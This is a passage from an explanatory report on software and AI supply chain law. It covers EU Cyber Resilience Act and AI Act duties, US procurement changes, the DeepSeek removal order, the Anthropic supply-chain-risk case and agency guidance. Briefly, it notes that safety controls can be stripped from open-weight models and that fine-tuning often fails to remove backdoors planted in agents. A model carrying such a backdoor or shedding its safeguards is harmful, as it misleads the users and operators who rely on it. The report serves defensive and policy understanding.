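Releasing a model's weights also gives attackers the same freedom. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safety controls, and the House committees estimate that the computing needed to do this to one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. The developer can add protection only before it releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two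 weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

Replacing the supplier of a model is harder than replacing the supplier of code. Programmers who take over an abandoned package can repair it and release new versions. People with only a model's weights can keep using it and fine-tune it, but they cannot train its successor without suitable data and a large budget. They can switch to another developer's model, and a gateway such as LiteLLM makes the technical change easy. The new model will answer differently, though, so the shop would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. It could reduce this work by keeping its training conversations and a fixed set of test questions, and by trying a second model before it needs one.

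## What do laws and official guidance now require?

Governments have responded to these concerns with binding laws, purchasing rules and voluntary advice. The broadest laws are in the European Union, where companies that sell software are responsible for the components inside it. The United States relies mostly on purchasing rules, and in January 2026 it dropped its main government-wide rule for software suppliers.

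| Instrument | Who has to comply | Main duty | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers and, in part, open source stewards | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; no fines for stewards |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other main duties | Manufacturers | Secure design, updates, an SBOM and checks on components | 11 December 2027 | The same maximum |
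| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US federal purchasing policy | Suppliers, if an agency's contract requires it | Whatever evidence of security the agency asks for | January 2026 | Contract remedies, and fraud claims for false statements |
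| US defence authorization act for 2026 | The Defense Department and, through contracts, its suppliers | Remove DeepSeek's AI; create an AI security framework | December 2025 | Mainly loss of business |
| Eight-agency guidance on AI supply chains | Nobody | Voluntary advice | October 2025 | None |

### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that sells such a product under its own name. Manufacturers based outside the EU have the same duties if they sell in the EU.

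On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on interpreting the Act. The guidance is not binding, but national authorities will probably use it to interpret the Act consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another firm's summary, explains that software counts as a product if users download or install it and run it themselves. Software that runs only on the supplier's servers normally falls outside the Act.

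The online shop's chatbot is therefore probably not a product while it runs only on the shop's own website. If the shop sells a copy for a second shop to install, the first shop becomes a manufacturer and is responsible for the security of the whole chatbot, including the open source packages it didn't write.

### Reporting since September 2026

An actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw in the product that attackers are known to be using, starts the reporting period. So does a severe incident that affects the product's security. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a review for a French free software site, gives the example of a severe incident in which malicious code runs in the product or on its users' systems, even if nobody has identified a flaw. A company that shipped a product containing LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious version released on 21 October 2026, could therefore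 have had something to report.

If the shop learns at 09:00 on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the chatbot it sold, it must send an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 09:00 on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within one month after the fuller notification, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*.

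The shop files its reports on one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. When the site opened, companies had to type their reports into about twenty fields and could not attach files, according to Fermigier.

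The duty also covers products that were already on the market. But it applies to a flaw in a dependency only if the product contains the vulnerable code and can reach it. Manufacturers therefore don't have to report irrelevant matches from SBOM scanners, though they first have to establish that a match is irrelevant.

Small companies must also meet the 24-hour deadline, but authorities cannot fine them for missing it. The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so such a rule would not have applied during the months before anyone noticed the SolarWinds attack.

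Dozens of security specialists objected to the reporting plan in a 2023 open letter. They feared that governments would collect details of unpatched flaws and that spies or thieves could obtain them. The final law lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission set detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A delay reduces the number of people who see a dangerous report, but the first national team still receives it.

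### What manufacturers must do from December 2027

The remaining duties cover the product's whole life. A manufacturer must assess the risks, sell the product without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. The manufacturer must also test the product regularly and document how it meets the requirements.

The SBOM becomes compulsory on the same date, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* guide. It must be machine-readable but needs to cover only the top-level dependencies. The typical Java project that listed 8 packages and ended up with 127 could comply by listing only the 8. Under CISA's voluntary US standard, it would list all 127. The EU minimum would therefore miss many components like liblzma, the XZ library that reached OpenSSH through another dependency.

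Manufacturers don't have to publish their SBOMs. Authorities can request them for certain kinds of product to find out which components Europe depends on most, and they share the results only in combined, anonymous form. This could help governments find little-known libraries that need funding, although SBOMs that list only direct dependencies would leave out the indirect ones.

The Act also requires manufacturers to exercise "due diligence" over third-party components. A manufacturer has to take reasonable care that these components don't make its product insecure, and the amount of care depends on the risk. It might check whether a package still receives security fixes, search for it in a vulnerability database or run extra tests. According to Orrick, this does not make the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that each open source component individually complies with the Act.

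If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. This partly addresses free riding, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pay anyone to review or release the fix.

The European Union's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) sets the maximum fine for breaking these main duties or the reporting rules. Member states decide the detailed penalties. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a product, which may matter more to a small firm than a fine meant for a large one.

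A separate EU directive on defective products lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. It excludes free and open source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for harm caused by defects in the software.

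### What changes for unpaid maintainers?

The Commission's first proposal, in 2022, alarmed open source groups. They feared that volunteers could take on the duties of a software company by accepting donations or because a business used their code. That depended largely on what the law meant by "commercial activity".

The final law places no duties on people who contribute code to a project they don't control, or on maintainers who publish a package without trying to make money from it. Lasse Collin, as an unpaid maintainer, would therefore have had no duties for XZ Utils, but a company that sold a device containing XZ Utils would have had to exercise due diligence over that component. The Act doesn't oblige maintainers to answer security questionnaires from manufacturers.

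The European Union's explanatory text lists donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but exempts donations accepted without the aim of making a profit. The July 2026 guidance settles most of the doubt about when this exemption applies. Under the guidance, a donation link alone does not show an aim to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the costs, but donations that users effectively have to pay to get the software still count as a price.

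The law also created a new category, the open source steward. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation or company, that gives lasting support to open source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. Individuals cannot be stewards. Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* reproduces the main duty, which is to have a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities. Stewards must also cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws and severe incidents in projects they help develop. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines.

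Package registries and model hubs have a similar protection. Merely hosting a component does not count as selling it, so a public registry is not responsible for every package it stores. A registry or hub that supplies software commercially can still have duties, and an organisation that hosts a project may count as its steward if it also plays a main role in sustaining it.

Many open source companies give away one edition of a program and sell another. Fermigier found that the English version of the Act defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", while the French text has "other than *the* manufacturer". The English wording seems to bar a company that makes any product from being a steward, whereas the French wording bars a company only from holding both roles for the same product. Both versions have equal legal force. The Commission's guidance is more permissive than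 either, as it lets a company be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. However, the Commission could change its guidance, and a court need not follow it.

Industry got some of what it wanted as well. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes changes that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger a new round of compliance work, which would have given manufacturers a reason to delay fixes.

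In September 2026, Fermigier noted that the EU had not yet published any of the technical standards that manufacturers could follow to show compliance with the Act, and had no working scheme for certifying the security of open source projects. The Act allows for such a scheme, and manufacturers or public bodies could pay for a project's assessment. Until they do, the Act gives companies more reasons to care about a small library but does not give its maintainer more time to work on it.

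### Is a downloadable model a product?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an application that contains a model is a product if a company sells it for customers to install. Whether a model on its own counts is less clear, because the Act defines software as consisting of computer code, and a safetensors file contains only numbers and labels. A download that also includes scripts or a program to run the model fits the definition more easily.

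Even if a model is a product, its developer has duties as a manufacturer only if it supplies the model commercially. A company that charges for its model would have these duties, while a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model normally would not. The position is less clear for the many developers who give away weights and earn money from an online service. The Act treats some free software as commercial if it helps the supplier sell something else, so these developers can't assume that a free download is exempt.

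According to Orrick, the Commission may issue further guidance on how the EU's Cyber Resilience Act fits with its AI Act. For now, the shop's safest course is to treat the model as a component, because it must assess the risks of the finished chatbot whether or not the weights are legally software.

The AI Act has its own exemptions for open source. The broadest covers AI systems released under free and open source licences, but it does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties, such as many chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. A separate exemption removes these duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone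 use, change and share it.

The developer still has to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The summary covers broad sources, so it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. The exemption also removes the duty to give downstream companies information about the model, even though those companies may have no contract through which to ask for it.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude open-weight models from the exemption if their licences forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms, as some new Chinese licences do. The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

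A common estimate of training effort multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For a model with 7 billion parameters that read 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations,

or about a sixteenth of the limit. The shop would not take over the original developer's duties by fine-tuning this model. Under the same guidelines, that normally happens only if the new training takes more than a third of the original effort, and training on 18,000 customer conversations would take a tiny fraction of that.

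### How the United States dropped its supplier pledge

The American approach began with Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021 after the SolarWinds attack. It required federal agencies to buy software only from producers that followed secure development practices, and it made SBOMs part of national policy. An executive order can't regulate companies in general, but this one affects the many that sell software to the government.

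In 2022 the White House budget office turned the order into a rule for agencies. Before using a product, an agency had to obtain an attestation, a signed statement that the producer followed certain practices. The final form, published in March 2024, covered practices such as protecting the build environment and keeping records of where components came from. A senior company official had to sign it. Open source software that an agency downloaded for free was exempt.

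These statements were hard to check. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered agencies to require supporting evidence as well, which CISA would check centrally. President Trump cancelled those requirements in June 2025, but he kept the work on the underlying technical standards and told agencies to handle flaws in AI software through their normal vulnerability processes.

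In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation rule, arguing that it was burdensome and put paperwork ahead of security. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs, based on its own view of risk. It can still use the old attestation form or require an SBOM in a contract. A supplier that knowingly lies to win a federal contract can face a claim for three times the government's loss.

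A signed form would not have stopped the intruders at SolarWinds, and a small supplier might have spent its security budget on lawyers. But with a common form, every supplier at least answered the same questions. A company that sells to ten agencies may now get ten different sets of questions, and an agency with few specialists may ask nothing useful.

### Defence contracts and Chinese models

Congress went further for defence in the authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Defense Department to create a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The framework must cover risks such as poisoned data, tampering, theft and insider threats, with stricter protection for the most capable systems. The department must then add it to its contract rules. The act also required a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Suppliers have to follow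 the framework only when it appears in their contracts.

The same act orders the department to remove from its systems AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its backer, High Flyer, with exceptions for purposes such as research. A supplier therefore has to know which model its product contains. The "parent model" entry in an SBOM for AI would help only if everyone in the supply chain filled it in honestly.

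Several governments, including those of Texas and Australia in early 2025, have also barred DeepSeek from official devices. These bans do not restrict what private companies build. In June 2025, members of both major US parties introduced a wider federal ban, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would create a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and stop federal agencies from using it in most cases. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

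EU countries can take similar steps. The Cyber Resilience Act deals only with technical security, and it leaves them free to restrict suppliers for other reasons if they comply with the rest of EU law.

### The American company labelled a "supply chain risk"

In March 2026 the Defense Department used a supply chain law to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". That label more often goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

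Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September.

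Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government on the first. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

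The second case depended on the meaning of "supply chain risk". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the law refers to the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The majority disagreed, holding that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully. In its view, the supplier's actions matter regardless of the reason for them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

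CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that an openly stated licence condition could now get a supplier excluded. Its members have an obvious interest in preventing that. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the request when he wrote on 20 November. Unless it changes the result, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands despite Lin's ruling on the other law.

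The majority reads "supply chain risk" to cover much more than tampering or accidental flaws. A customer can reasonably worry that a supplier will refuse an important use, just as it can worry about losing access to a foreign model. Hashes, signatures and SBOMs don't help with that problem, so the customer needs suitable contract terms or a second supplier. A company that sees "supply chain risk" on an official list needs to find out which kind of risk the government means.

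### What eight security agencies advise

On 16 October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its seven partners published guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and they updated it on 5 March 2026. The guidance divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and outside services. For each part, it lists questions to ask a supplier, such as how it knows that nobody has tampered with its training data.

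The agencies recommend getting data from trusted sources, and storing and testing new data in isolation before training on it. For models, they recommend file formats that can't run code, a register of approved versions, and fresh tests before each new version goes into use. They also want buyers to require an SBOM and an AIBOM, and to write duties such as incident reporting into contracts. No government enforces this advice, but a buyer can make it binding on its own supplier by contract.

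The experiments support some of the advice better than the rest. Safer file formats remove the risk from pickle files, and the agencies say these formats rarely have significant disadvantages. But PyTorch's weights-only mode can't load some popular models, so some users will have to convert a model or choose another.

The agencies also suggest fine-tuning a model, or removing some of its weights, to disrupt malicious changes, but warn that this can make the model perform worse. In the experiments on agents, fine-tuning on clean data often failed to remove backdoors. The shop could try fine-tuning as an extra precaution, but should still limit what the chatbot can do.

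The advice on reproducible builds is rarely practical for large models. A small company would get more from the advice to keep a register of approved models, which could be a single page listing each model's name, version, source and hash.
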